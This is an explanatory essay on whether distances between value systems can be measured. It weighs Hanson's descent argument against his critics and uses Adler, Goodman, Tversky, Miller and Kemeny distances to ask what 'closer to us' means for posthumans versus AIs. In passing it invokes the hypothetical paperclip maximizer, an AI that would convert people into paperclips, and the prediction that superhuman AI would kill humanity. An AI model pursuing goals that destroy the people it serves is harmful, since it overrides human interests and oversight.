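# Whether distances between value systems can be meaningfully measured

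## Where the question comes from, and what degree and kind mean

People often compare whole value systems. A value system is whatever determines how an agent ranks possible outcomes, including the agent's concepts and its ways of changing its mind. A historian may write that Roman values were closer to ours than Spartan ones, and a grandparent may complain that the young have drifted far from what the family used to care about. These comparisons use spatial words such as "near", "far", "drift" and "gap". Writers on the very long-term future rely on such words more than most, because they compare a future run by our remote descendants with one run by machines, and much of their argument depends on which would be further from us. Whether "further" has a definite meaning here is a question for ethics and measurement theory as much as for AI research.

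Part of a person's value system is how she ranks outcomes. Ana, for example, would most like to have dinner with friends this evening, next to watch a film at home, and least of all to work late. A utility function assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes, and hers might assign 10, 6 and 0. The 6 means that she would be as content with the film for certain as with a gamble that gave her a 60% chance of the dinner and a 40% chance of working late. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so 120, 112 and 100 would represent the same preferences. Her value system also includes things that the numbers leave out, such as her idea of what a friend is and her readiness to give up the dinner if she learned that her brother was ill.

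Two imaginary creatures recur in the debate about the future. The paperclip maximizer is an AI that cares only about how many paperclips exist and would turn everything, including people, into more of them. Writers also use the name for any powerful optimizer whose ideal future would be worthless to us. The strange posthuman is a distant descendant of humanity whose values have changed so much that we would find them hard to share. Many people feel that the paperclip maximizer is alien in a way that the posthuman, however odd, is not.

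### Hanson's argument from descent

The economist Robin Hanson, who worked in AI research from 1984 to 1993, distrusts that feeling. In a 2012 comment on the paper "Intelligence Explosion", he treated the control of AI values as a problem of conflict between generations, and he set out the case at length in a series of 2023 essays.

In *To Imagine AI, Imagine No AI*, Hanson (2023) asks what would happen if we somehow stopped AIs from ever taking control of civilization while our descendants went on competing and growing for millions or billions of years. He expects eyes, consciousness, reason, laughter, love, law and markets to last because they are so widely useful. Along other dimensions, he expects attitudes, habits and values to drift "without obvious limits". New technology would alter bodies and brains. Longer lives would mean more generations alive at once, and later generations would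 tend to win conflicts with earlier ones because they would be more capable and richer.

Hanson then turns to AIs in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, published in Quillette in 2023. He defines your "genes" as whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and your descendants' behaviour. For billions of years that meant DNA, but for at least the last ten thousand, he says, it has mostly meant culture. People want AIs to share their world, so they are giving AIs tendencies to express and value awe, laughter, love, friendship, art, music, markets, law, democracy, inquiry and liberty. AIs that help to build better AIs will tend to pass these tendencies on, which by Hanson's definition makes them literally our descendants. He had given an economic reason to expect this in another Quillette essay that April, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*. The jobs waiting for AIs are roughly human-shaped, so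 their makers will shape them to think and act roughly as humans do.

The last step is that natural selection generally favours creatures that favour their descendants, even descendants very unlike themselves. Hanson imagines someone who wants to keep everybody on Earth because people who left would change, multiply and one day outnumber those who stayed. Since no space people exist yet, this policy would only prevent some of our own descendants from existing, not defend anyone against a rival. Hanson says AIs would spread through the space of possible minds much as settlers would spread through the solar system. Yet few people who want to slow AI until we can control its values would also slow social change until we could control the values of our human descendants. He attributes this difference to partiality, and much of the alarm about AI to a fear of change that people would feel about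 any distant future if they saw it clearly enough. Hanson (2025) makes the same point in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who predict in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill us. He argues that if you can predict almost nothing about what a mind will later want from its training, and if states of mind worth having are rare, then human descendants altered by selection should worry us as much as AI does.

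The argument is weakest where it moves from what selection favours to what anyone should want. A preference can be bad for your lineage and still be yours on full consideration. Hanson partly grants this. In a debate that the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrased in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Hanson claims only that when a theory predicts one of his preferences, he has some reason to keep it, given how poorly people know their own deepest wants. The argument also depends on a loose sense of "descendant". Defining genes so broadly makes it easy to show that AIs descend from us, but descent then guarantees very little resemblance, and the original worry was that AIs would not resemble us.

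### What the critics deny

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), breaks Hanson's case into two claims about distance, that AIs will be more like us than the pessimists think and that future humans will be less like us than they assume. Carlsmith thinks the claim about AIs is not argued for enough, since a system trained to fit into a human economy need not have values that resemble human ones. He takes the claim about humans more seriously, and supposes for the sake of argument that human values drift until our descendants are "as paperclippers relative to us". He says this would be a reason to want more control over the human future as well, not a reason to relax about AI. On this supposition, the strange posthuman and the paperclip maximizer are equally worthless to us despite their different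 ancestry.

Others doubt that human values have moved so far. In the debates as Lantz retells them, the AI researcher Katja Grace suggests that a core, such as caring about the experience of happiness, has stayed the same while the means to it changed. Hanson replies that the ancients cared little about happiness compared with us. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz says he would be mostly fine with a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC, and thinks an average ancient Greek would, after some shock, find much to approve of today. Hanson answers with a list of things such a visitor would miss: worship of the old gods, respect for lineage, deference to elders, and devotion to family over romance. He dismisses the paperclip maximizer as a cartoonish extreme that no evolutionary setting would promote. But when Mowshowitz presses him, he admits that vast uniformity would disappoint him, so he too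 has a limit on what he would welcome, based on complexity rather than descent.

His opponents would say that this is their boundary as well. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reminds Hanson, in the same retelling, that Yudkowsky's circle fears replacement by something trivial, not by something different. Yudkowsky and Soares describe themselves, in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their book, as people whose affection reaches to whatever strange minds humanity may one day build. An unsigned comment under *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* makes the point with an engine. Most ways of banging iron together do not produce one, and nobody infers that every change to a car's design will wreck it. A knowledgeable change may leave the engine running where a random change to the blueprint would ruin it. (The underlying claim,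 that intense optimization for slightly different values would leave little of what we care about, goes by the name of value fragility.)

Aaronson worries about the pace of change. He thinks people would accept even an enormous total change if each generation changed by only 1%, whereas an abrupt takeover leaves them little chance to influence what replaces them. In his 2025 essay, Hanson answers this kind of objection by saying that clock time matters less than how many events the creatures concerned live through. Neither says what the 1% would be a percentage of, though Aaronson comes close to asking. When Hanson describes a random walk through a space of values, in which many people expect to reach regions they would not care for, Aaronson says he does not know what the measure on that space is supposed to be. Hanson responds by separating the AIs that people first create from those that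 evolve later, but does not define the measure.

The blogger Peter McCluskey, a sympathetic reader of Hanson, made the related complaint that both camps talk as if AIs must be either 100% or 0% our descendants. He cares how much of his "genes", culture included, his successors embody, and he expects at least some AIs to be human enough to preserve part of what he values. He does not count AIs as descendants to the extent that their makers install whatever values are easiest to implement. To the extent that AIs copy the culture of influential people, he feels the same mixture of approval and unease that he would feel about those people's children. McCluskey also separates the factual question of how closely AIs will resemble us from the value question of how to feel about successors that carry on only a modest fraction of us.

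That is a better way to put the matter, and it makes the lack of a measure more obvious. Hanson's list has eleven items, from awe to liberty. A successor that kept only markets, law and inquiry would inherit three of the eleven, or 27%. If we split "art" into painting, poetry and dance, the same successor would inherit 23%. In Lantz's retelling, Hanson raises a version of this difficulty himself. You might not mind losing a favourite song if hip hop survives, or losing hip hop if music survives, or even losing music, so long as people enjoy something complex and difficult that rewards skill. He can find no principle for deciding where to stop.

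### Degree and kind

The American philosopher Mortimer Adler spent years trying to settle what "in degree" and "in kind" mean, because he wanted to know how human beings differ from other animals. He lectured on the subject in Chicago in 1966 and published a book, *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes*, in 1967.

Two things differ in degree when they share a property and one has more of it. In *Intellect*, a later book reprinted in part in 2020, Adler gives the example of two runways, one longer than the other. In the 1966 lecture *The continuity of nature, part 1*, he says that intermediates are always possible. For example, a runway could always be built with a length between those of two others.

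Adler calls a difference in degree an apparent difference in kind when the intermediates are possible but missing. Blacking out a few bands of a rainbow makes the remaining colours look like separate kinds of thing, but uncovering those bands restores the continuum. On his reading of Darwin, species look distinct because the varieties that once connected them have died out. Part 2 of the lecture cites a thought experiment by the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky, in which every possible combination of genes exists in equal numbers and there are therefore no discrete groups of organisms.

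A real difference in kind exists when one thing has a property that the other lacks, with nothing in between. Vertebrates, for example, differ in kind from invertebrates because they have backbones. One such property is enough, and Adler insists that finding more makes us surer that the difference exists but does not enlarge it. Differences in kind therefore have no size, which is a problem for the view that they are very large distances.

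Adler divides real differences in kind according to what explains them. You can walk on ice, swim in water and breathe in vapour, but the three differ because their molecules move at different rates, and the state changes when that rate crosses a critical point. He calls such a difference in kind superficial. *Identity and "The Difference"*, a 1968 RAND Corporation paper by the philosopher Judith Economos, puts the definition in symbols. Slightly simplified, *x* and *y* differ superficially in kind when *x* has the property *Q* and *y* lacks it, both have a graded property *P*, *P*(*x*) is above a threshold *θ* and *P*(*y*) is below it, and their positions relative to *θ* explain why *x* has *Q* and *y* does not.

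A difference in kind is radical when no threshold on an underlying continuum explains it. Adler hesitated to offer an example from nature below the human level because he was fairly sure someone would find a difference of degree underneath. Arithmetic provides a safer example, since three is odd and four is even, and no gradual increase in an underlying quantity explains the difference. Adler's own candidate was human conceptual thought, which he suspected needed something immaterial, and he was willing to let an experiment test this. In a lecture at Aspen in August 1967, reprinted in 2007, he said that if a machine could converse so well that a questioner could only guess which party was human, this would prove that matter can think and that humans differ from the rest of nature only superficially. Hanson wrote in his April 2023 essay that the best AIs now seem to pass this test. If they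 do, the human difference is superficial by Adler's rule.

Adler argued that if humans and animals differed only in degree, no principle would forbid a human elite to treat everyone else as farmers treat livestock. Even a superficial difference in kind did not satisfy him, because he thought full personhood required free will, and free will required something non-physical. Few people need to follow him that far, because a superficial difference in kind can still matter. The difference between ice and water matters to a skater even though it can be fully explained in terms of molecules.

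Economos raised more damaging objections. A man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one, so a difference isn't important just because it is one of kind. The definition of a radical difference also seems to cover any two physical objects, since they occupy different places and nothing can half-occupy a place. Adler would therefore have to restrict which properties count. She also wondered whether some differences in kind come more from our theories than from the things themselves. For example, a single molecule has no temperature, but only because physicists do not define temperature for single molecules.

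The same applies to values. Any two people differ in kind if "wants to see Lisbon before June" counts as a property, so anyone who says that two value systems differ in kind has to say in what respect, and why that respect matters. For example, some people give great weight to honouring their ancestors, some give it a little and some give it none. By Adler's definition, giving it none differs in kind from giving it a little, but the difference is superficial because the weight can shrink gradually to nothing. It is harder to place on that scale someone who lacks the concept of honour and could not say what the others were giving weight to.

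Adler's distinctions also limit what each side in the dispute over AI can prove. Even if Hanson is right that a chain of small changes will connect us to the strangest posthumans, there could still be a real difference in kind between the two ends, just as ice warmed by a hundredth of a degree at a time still turns to water. His critics may be able to show that a paperclip maximizer lacks something we have, but they would need a further argument to show that no series of possible minds connects us to it.

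### Three questions about distance

Three questions tend to get mixed up when people say that one value system is far from another.

In one sense, defining a distance between value systems is easy. We can give two agents the same hundred choices and count their disagreements. It is a mathematical question whether this count behaves as a distance should, so that the distance between two agents is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third.

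There may be no single correct distance between two value systems, just as two villages on either side of a mountain are close for a pilot and far apart for a driver. Suppose someone agrees with you about ninety-nine choices in a hundred, but the remaining choice is whether to have you killed. That person is close to you if you count disagreements and far from you if you estimate the damage. Someone has to argue for using one measure over the other, or else say what each is for.

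Value systems might be spread out evenly, or they might form clusters with empty regions between them. A region might be empty because nothing can exist there, or because nothing happens to exist there yet, as with the blacked-out bands in Adler's rainbow. Surveying actual minds cannot establish which explanation is correct. Even a true gap would not amount to a difference in kind, and value systems that are close together could still differ in kind. For example, seven and eight are neighbours on the number line but differ in kind because one is odd and the other even, while seven and 7,000,001 are millions apart but both odd.

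## What a measure of distance must satisfy, and whether similarity is in the eye of the describer

Counting how often two agents disagree over the same hundred choices does give a proper distance. The count is also a convenient example of what mathematicians require of one. They write *d*(*a*, *b*) for the distance from *a* to *b*, which is never negative, and they call *d* a metric if it meets three conditions for any *a*, *b* and *c*:

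- *d*(*a*, *b*) = 0 exactly when *a* and *b* are the same.
- *d*(*a*, *b*) = *d*(*b*, *a*), or symmetry.
- *d*(*a*, *c*) ≤ *d*(*a*, *b*) + *d*(*b*, *c*), the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through *b* never shortens the trip.

The condition about zero is hard to meet when measuring values. Two different lists of scores can express Ana's preferences equally well, so a distance between lists would put Ana at a nonzero distance from herself. Mathematicians who compare reward functions, the scoring rules used to train some AI systems, avoid this by treating lists that express the same preferences as one. The count of disagreements has the opposite problem, because it can put two different people at distance zero. Ana and Ben may answer all hundred questions alike, although she is kind from sympathy and he from fear of hell, and they might disagree on a further question. The count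 is therefore a metric on answer sheets but only a pseudometric on people.

Symmetry means that if the strange posthumans are far from us, we are equally far from them. A count of disagreements is symmetric, but some of what people mean by distance is not, such as how much one person would mind living by another's rules. A vegetarian who thinks that meat is murder would find a meat eater's household unbearable, while the meat eater would only slightly mind living in the vegetarian's.

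The triangle inequality matters most for drift. The count satisfies it because wherever Ana and Carl give different answers, Ben must differ from at least one of them, so the count between Ana and Carl can't exceed the sum of their counts with Ben. If each generation disagrees with its parents about at most one of the hundred choices, people twenty generations apart disagree about at most twenty. Some other measures don't guarantee such a limit. If we place attitudes on a line and square the gaps between them, as statisticians often do, a step of size 1 counts as 1, but a hundred such steps in the same direction produce a distance of 10,000.

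Even with the guarantee, enough small steps can lead anywhere. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Distance Functions are Hard*, describes how a few researchers ran into this problem when they tried to define what makes two mathematical proofs alike. They counted proofs as similar if a series of small edits could turn one into the other, with a valid proof at every stage. But suppose a theorem has a long proof and a completely different one-line proof. You can make a small edit that adds the line to the end of the long proof, then delete the long proof bit by bit, so the definition counts the two as similar. In the same way, someone could acquire a faint liking for paperclips and then lose every other interest, one at a time.

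A measure can also meet all three conditions and be useless. The psychologist Amos Tversky pointed out in *Features of Similarity* (1977) that they hold if we set the distance between any two different things at 1, but then your sister's values, if they differ from yours at all, are as far from yours as a paperclip maximizer's.

### Farther and twice as far

What we can infer from a distance also depends on the kind of scale it uses. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers is meaningful. For example, we can't tell from the finishing places in a race whether the winner was ahead by a second or an hour. On an interval scale, differences are meaningful too, so the rise from 10°C to 20°C is the same size as the rise from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68°F and 50°F. A ratio scale, such as length, has a natural zero,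 so 20 metres is twice as long as 10 metres whatever the unit.

On an ordinal scale, we may replace each number *x* with any increasing function of *x*. On an interval scale, we may replace it only with *px* + *q*, where *p* is positive, and on a ratio scale only with *px*. A claim about distance has a definite meaning if it stays true under every replacement the scale allows.

Distances between value systems seem to have a natural zero, because every system is at distance zero from itself, but a zero isn't enough to make sense of "twice as far". Suppose we can only rank the distances, with the Romans closest to us, then the Spartans, then the paperclip maximizer. We could label those distances 1, 2 and 4, or just as well 1, 50 and 51. The maximizer is twice as far from us as the Spartans under the first labels, but hardly any farther under the second. To justify "twice", we need a way to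 show that two distances are equal and to add them together, as a surveyor does by laying a measuring rod end to end. Counting disagreements provides a way by treating all disagreements as the same size, but someone has to decide to treat them that way.

We can't determine from an ordering of gaps whether the triangle inequality holds, as Tversky noted. Gaps of 1, 1 and 4 violate it, but adding 10 to each gives 11, 11 and 14, which satisfy it and have the same order. An ordering is enough for much of the dispute over AI successors, because people want to know whether the maximizer is farther from us than the posthuman. But Aaronson's idea that people would accept a change of 1% per generation requires a ratio scale.

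### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman doubted that there was any similarity to measure until someone specified the respect in which things were being compared. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), he called similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". In one of his examples, a bystander at an airport check-in desk may sort the luggage by shape and colour, while the pilot cares about its weight and the passengers about who owns it and where it is going. In another, two glasses hold colourless liquid and a third holds something bright red. The colourless pair look most alike, but one contains water and the other hydrochloric acid, while the red liquid is water with a drop of vegetable dye. A thirsty man who knew this would group the two glasses of water together.

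Goodman compares this with motion, which makes sense only relative to a frame of reference. But he thinks that while saying what a train is moving relative to completes the statement that it moves, saying in what respect two things are similar makes the word "similar" unnecessary. "The Romans were like us in respecting written law" means only that the Romans respected written law and so do we. The same applies to counts, since we can replace "The Romans are closer to us than the Spartans are" with "The Romans agree with us on 70 of these questions, and the Spartans on 55". Somebody comparing Romans with Spartans loses little by making this replacement, provided that the list of questions is a good one.

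Even a single graded quality can allow more than one measure of distance. In vibrations per second, middle C is much closer to the D beside it than to the C an octave higher, but many listeners would say that the two Cs are more alike. The same is true of attitudes to religion. We can order people from fervent believers to fervent atheists, with the indifferent in the middle, or by how much the question matters to them, which puts fervent believers and fervent atheists side by side.

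Another of Goodman's examples shows that finding an overlap between each pair of periods would not establish the common core that Katja Grace suggests human values have kept. Goodman imagines three discs, one half red and half blue, one half blue and half yellow, and one half yellow and half red. Any two share a colour, but no colour appears on all three. Similarly, the ancients might share some values with medieval people, medieval people might share others with us, and we might share still others with the ancients, without any value being common to all three.

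An obvious way round Goodman's complaint is to leave nothing out and count every property that two things share. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969 that this fails, in a result known as the ugly duckling theorem because it makes a duckling as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. Suppose that we have four things: you, a Roman, a strange posthuman and a paperclip maximizer. Treat a predicate, meaning anything that can be true or false of a thing, as fixed by which of the four it is true of. Each of the four is either in or out, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 predicates. Now count those that are true of both you and the Roman:

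- true of you and the Roman only
- true of you, the Roman and the posthuman
- true of you, the Roman and the maximizer
- true of all four

That makes four, and the count for you and the maximizer is also four, because we again fix two of the things and let the other two vary. Another four predicates are true of neither member of the pair, so any two of the things agree on half of the sixteen. With *n* things, any two share 2<sup>*n*−2</sup> of the 2<sup>*n*</sup> predicates. Goodman gives nearly the same count, but leaves out the predicate that is true of nothing.

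Ordinary words joined by "and", "or" and "not" will produce the property "is either you or the maximizer", even if it doesn't seem like a real one. An example is "is reading this sentence or wants only paperclips". Shared preferences are just as easy to multiply. You and the maximizer would both prefer the Sun not to explode on Monday, and every later day adds another shared preference. Any total of shared values therefore depends on what someone has already decided to leave off the list.

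### Miller's weather

Counting only a short list of sensible properties excludes the absurd predicates, but the philosopher David Miller showed in the 1970s that it doesn't give a unique count. Miller was attacking an idea from the philosophy of science, that one false theory can be closer to the truth than another because it gets fewer things wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his argument with an example about weather. Suppose it is hot, rainy and windy. Theory A is that it is cold (meaning "not hot"), rainy and windy, and theory B is that it is cold, dry and still. A seems to contain one mistake and B three.

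Another community might describe the weather in different terms. They have our word "hot", but instead of "rainy" they have "Minnesotan", which means "hot if and only if rainy", and instead of "windy" they have "Arizonan", which means "hot if and only if windy". An "if and only if" statement is true when both sides are true or both are false, so cold, dry weather counts as Minnesotan but cold, rainy weather does not.

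| | Hot | Rainy | Windy | Mistakes | Hot | Minnesotan | Arizonan | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | yes | yes | yes | | yes | yes | yes | |
| Theory A | no | yes | yes | 1 | no | no | no | 3 |
| Theory B | no | no | no | 3 | no | yes | yes | 1 |

Either vocabulary can describe every possible state of the weather, but the theory with fewer mistakes in one has more in the other. Having words with complicated definitions is not a reason to dismiss the second vocabulary, because people who grew up with it could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan" and make the same objection to ours.

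The same thing happens with lists of values, where the second vocabulary isn't even strange. Vera cares about the suffering of her compatriots, of foreigners and of animals. Walter cares about foreigners and animals but not about his compatriots. A paperclip maximizer cares about none of the three groups. If we ask whether each cares about compatriots, about foreigners and about animals, Walter differs from Vera on one question and the maximizer differs from her on three. But we could also ask whether each cares about compatriots, treats foreigners the same as compatriots, and treats animals the same as compatriots. Walter now differs from Vera on all three questions, and the maximizer differs from her only on the first, because it treats all three groups alike.

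The logician Pavel Tichý answered Miller by denying that the two vocabularies describe the same possibilities. He held that a possibility's identity depends partly on which other possibilities lie next to it. "Cold, rainy and windy" is one step from the truth in our vocabulary, and its supposed translation is three steps away, so they can't be the same possibility. This avoids the contradiction, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the result as worrying. Two groups of forecasters could face the same weather and hold corresponding theories, yet one group would be close to the truth and the other far from it. If the same held for values, people who described Vera in different terms could not disagree about how far the maximizer is from her, because they would be talking about different distances.

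### How people judge likeness

Goodman and Miller argue about what a measure could be. Tversky wanted to know how people actually judge similarity, and he found that their judgments often break the rules for a metric. In his contrast model, each thing is a set of features. If *A* and *B* are the features of *a* and *b*, the similarity of *a* to *b* is

*S*(*a*, *b*) = *θf*(*A* ∩ *B*) − *αf*(*A* − *B*) − *βf*(*B* − *A*)

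Here *A* ∩ *B* is the set of features that *a* and *b* share, *A* − *B* is the set that only *a* has, and *B* − *A* is the set that only *b* has. The function *f* measures how prominent a set of features is, and *θ*, *α* and *β* are the non-negative weights that people give to each part. Tversky expected that people who are asked how similar *a* is to *b* would focus on *a*, which makes *α* larger than *β*. Suppose that a small sect and a large church share five features, the sect has two others, the church has six others, and each feature counts as 1. With *θ* = 1, *α* = 0.8 and *β* = 0.2, the similarity of the sect to the church is 5 − 1.6 − 1.2 = 2.2, and the similarity of the church to the sect is 5 − 4.8 − 0.4 = −0.2.

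To test this, Tversky gave Israeli students 21 pairs of countries in which one country was more prominent than the other. Of the 69 students asked which order they preferred for each comparison, 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" over the reverse. Two further groups of 77 rated the pairs on a 20-point scale, with the order switched between groups. On average, they rated the less prominent country as more similar to the more prominent one than the other way round. If this carries over to values, the same person may judge "AIs will be like us" and "we are like AIs" differently.

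Judgments of similarity and difference also weren't exact opposites. When students chose the more similar of two pairs, 67% picked West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. When another group chose the more different pair, 70% also picked the Germanys. The students knew more about the Germanys, so they knew of more features that the two countries shared and more that distinguished them. Tversky's explanation is that people give shared features more weight when judging similarity than when judging difference.

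This matters in the debate about the future because the maximizer is so much simpler than the posthumans. Take the eleven things on Hanson's list, from awe to liberty, as our values. Suppose the posthumans keep six of them, lose five and add thirty of their own, while the maximizer loses all eleven and adds paperclips. If we count shared values, the posthumans are closer to us, with six to the maximizer's none. If we count the values that only one side has, the maximizer is closer, at a distance of 12 compared with 35 for the posthumans. Both counts are special cases of Tversky's formula, and the second is a metric.

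Judgments of similarity also depend on what else is being compared. When students were asked whether Sweden, Hungary or Poland was most like Austria, 49% chose Sweden and 36% Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% Hungary. Tversky thinks that people give a feature more weight when it helps them to sort the things in front of them. In another experiment, students rated pairs of neighbouring countries as more alike when the set included both European and American pairs than when every pair came from the same continent. Similarly, a strange posthuman may seem more like us when the comparison includes a paperclip maximizer. The posthuman, a Roman and we all have human ancestors, so ancestry helps to sort the group only when the machine is included.

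Tversky's experiments tested people's judgments, so they don't rule out a symmetric measure of value systems. The height difference between two mountains is the same in both directions, however people describe it. Tversky also accepted that symmetry holds in many contexts and is a useful approximation in many others. His example against the triangle inequality, adapted from William James, is that Jamaica resembles Cuba and Cuba resembles Russia, but Jamaica does not resemble Russia at all. The first comparison is about geography and the second about politics, so a defender of metrics can reply that the example combines two different kinds of similarity. But the experiments do undermine the habit of treating a feeling that some creature is "closer to us" as a measurement.

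His results also show that similarity is far from random when people share a context. One group of 40 students listed the features of twelve vehicles, from buses to sleds, and another group of 48 rated how similar the vehicles were. A formula using only the listed features, weighted by how often students mentioned them, correlated with the ratings at 0.87. A later critique, *On the similarity of features*, objects that people pick out features by noticing similarities, so no list of features can be independent of context, which brings back Goodman's difficulty. The students agreed about vehicles because they had grown up with the same ones, but people have no such shared experience of posthumans.

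### Are some descriptions more natural than others?

Many readers will feel that "rainy" is a better word for comparing weather than "Minnesotan". The philosopher David Lewis offered a theory that would explain why in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He accepts that if any class of things counts as a property, then any two things share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others. He concludes that we should recognise an elite minority of natural properties, which make things alike when they share them and explain what things can cause. Naturalness comes in degrees, so being metallic can be fairly natural, though less so than having a certain electric charge. If only natural properties count towards similarity, or if they count for more than others, Watanabe's tie disappears.

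Lewis applied the idea to desires. A woman's actions never settle what she wants, because some bizarre set of desires, paired with bizarre beliefs, would always have led her to do the same things. She might want a long life, or she might want a long life unless she was born on a Monday, in which case she wants to live for an even number of weeks. Lewis thinks that the simpler reading is correct by default, and that this is part of what it is to want something. If so, anyone who credits an agent with values has already treated some properties as more natural than others, and can hardly object to doing so again when measuring distance.

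That is a good answer to the Monday desire and to "is either you or the maximizer", but it helps less with Vera. Her two lists cover whom she cares about and whom she treats alike, and neither is gerrymandered. Moral philosophers have written about impartiality for centuries. Lewis's most natural properties also come from physics, so an agent that wanted as many electrons as possible would want something more natural, in his sense, than justice or friendship. So even if there were a natural ranking of properties, we would need a further reason to think it was the right one for comparing values.

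Some philosophers doubt that we need Lewis's elite properties. Eddon and Meacham, in *No Work For a Theory of Universals*, rework several of his theories to do without the perfectly natural ones. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors looks for naturalness in the way minds organise qualities. He pictures a space in which similar qualities lie close together, and proposes that a natural property occupies a region that includes everything between any two of its members. "Minnesotan" fails this test in our weather space, because hot, dry weather lies between hot, rainy weather and cold, dry weather, but only the last two are Minnesotan. Impartiality fails as well, because someone who cares only about compatriots lies between someone who cares about everyone and someone who cares about no one. Both pass if we build the space out of the other vocabulary, so we can use the test to find which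 properties suit a given space, but not to choose the space.

Douven and Gärdenfors (2019), in *What are natural concepts?*, suggest that natural concepts are the cells of an optimally designed similarity space. But a design can only be optimal for some purpose, and Scholz (2024), in *Conceptual Spaces*, concludes that this approach so far justifies our ways of reasoning only by their practical success. If Scholz is right, calling a description natural means calling it useful for some purpose, which we then need to identify.

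### Choosing a distance for a purpose

In ordinary life, people rarely get stuck on questions of similarity. The psychologists Medin, Goldstone and Gentner argue in *Respects for similarity* (1993) that comparing two things helps to settle the respects in which people compare them. A purpose for the comparison can settle them more firmly. One commenter under *Distance Functions are Hard* says that people don't have to use the same measure for every task. By the same reasoning, we could choose a distance between goals according to the scenario in which someone will pursue them.

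Whether this removes the arbitrariness depends on the purpose. Suppose a diplomat wants to know which neighbouring countries hers is likely to quarrel with. She can test several measures of distance between national values on the disputes of the past century and keep the one that predicts them best. She chose the question, but a rival with completely different values would get the same answer from the same data. Arbitrariness returns only when she goes beyond the data. Goodman observed that many different curves pass through any set of points on a graph, so the next point, wherever it falls, will be like the earlier ones in lying on one of those curves. In the same way, two measures could predict every human quarrel equally well and still disagree about whether we would get on with posthumans.

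Deciding which future to prefer is a different kind of purpose. A measure for it has to give more weight to the differences that matter more, and no record of past disputes can tell us which those are. If we use our own values as the weights, "closer to us" means something like "better by our standards". The measure may then be definite, but it can't give anyone an independent reason to prefer what is close. *Distance Functions are Hard* warns about this in AI research, suggesting that people who reduce a problem about values to finding the right distance function have usually made no progress, because the function they want depends on the values they were trying to define.

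A commenter disagreed, suggesting that almost all possible AIs, whatever their goals, could use the same measure of distance between concepts and lose very little. Another replied that "almost all" already assumes some way of weighing one set of goals against another. The suggestion may still work for measures that help an agent think, since a paperclip maximizer needs an accurate picture of the world as much as we do. It is less plausible for a measure of how bad it would be if someone else achieved their goals, because the maximizer and its victims would want different weights.

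A judgment of similarity can reasonably depend on a purpose. Goodman's thirsty man doesn't need a neutral reason to sort the glasses by whether they would kill him. People who compare futures have a harder problem because they disagree about what the comparison is for. Hanson wants to know how much of our inheritance will be passed on and whether his opponents are being partial, while his opponents want to know whether anything they care about will survive. Each side could choose a precise measure and apply it correctly, yet still reach opposite answers about which creature is farther away.

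## Comparing goals directly: distances between rankings and reward functions

The most direct way to compare two agents is to look only at which options each would choose over others, ignoring their reasons and concepts. Economists have long done this with rankings, and AI researchers have done it with reward functions since 2020. The distances they define are exact, and some come with theorems about how much one agent could lose if another agent's preferences prevailed.

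### Counting reversed pairs

Ana ranks dinner with friends first, a film second and working late last. Suppose Ben puts the film first, then the dinner, then work, while Carl puts work first, then the film, then the dinner. Three options make three pairs. Ben disagrees with Ana about one pair and Carl disagrees with her about all three, so Ben is at distance 1 from her and Carl at distance 3. The mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell derived this count from a set of axioms, and people now call it the Kemeny distance. (Some writers count each reversed pair twice, which changes only the unit.)

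A tie counts as half a reversal, so Dora, who doesn't care how she spends the evening, is at distance 1.5 from both Ana and Carl. This puts her halfway between Ana and someone with the opposite preferences.

The Kemeny distance is calculated from rankings, so the arbitrary zero and unit of utilities don't affect it. But it doesn't reflect how strongly people hold their preferences. The distance between Ana and Ben would be the same whether she barely preferred the dinner or had looked forward to it for months.

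Nishimura and Ok (2022), in *A class of dissimilarity semimetrics for preference relations*, object that the count also ignores where in a ranking the reversal occurs. Suppose two voters in the 2020 US presidential election both rank Trump and Biden above two minor candidates, and differ only in which of the two they rank first. Their Kemeny distance is the same as that between two Trump supporters who disagree only about the order of the minor candidates, yet only the first pair would vote for different candidates.

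Nishimura and Ok propose counting the differences in what the two agents would pick from every possible menu of options. With five options, swapping the top two changes the choice from eight menus, while swapping the bottom two changes it only for the menu containing just those two. Each changed choice counts twice, once for the option dropped and once for the option that replaces it, so the distances are 16 and 2. This fits the debate about the future better than Kemeny's count, because a very powerful agent will get something near the top of its ranking, and its opinion of the options at the bottom will hardly matter. But the measure gives every menu equal weight, and nobody knows which menus will arise in the future.

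### Why subtracting utilities fails

Unlike rankings, utilities show how strong preferences are. The obvious distance between two lists of utilities is the straight-line distance, which we get by subtracting one list from the other, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root.

Ana's utilities of 10, 6 and 0 express the same preferences as 120, 112 and 100, but the straight-line distance between those lists is about 183. If her preferences are instead written in tiny units, as 0.010, 0.006 and 0, and Carl's opposite preferences as 0, 0.004 and 0.010, the distance between Ana and Carl is only about 0.014. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that the same is true of reward functions, which can be arbitrarily far apart when they express the same preferences and arbitrarily close when they express opposite ones.

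We can fix this for a single choice by shifting each list so that its average is 0 and then rescaling it to a standard size. For an agent that acts over time, we need a further correction, because two sets of scores can also differ in ways that never affect what the agent does.

### Removing what makes no difference

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. A reward function assigns a number to each step based on the starting state, the action taken and the resulting state. The system looks for a policy, a rule for what to do in each state, that earns the highest expected total reward. This total usually discounts each reward by a factor *γ* for every step of delay.

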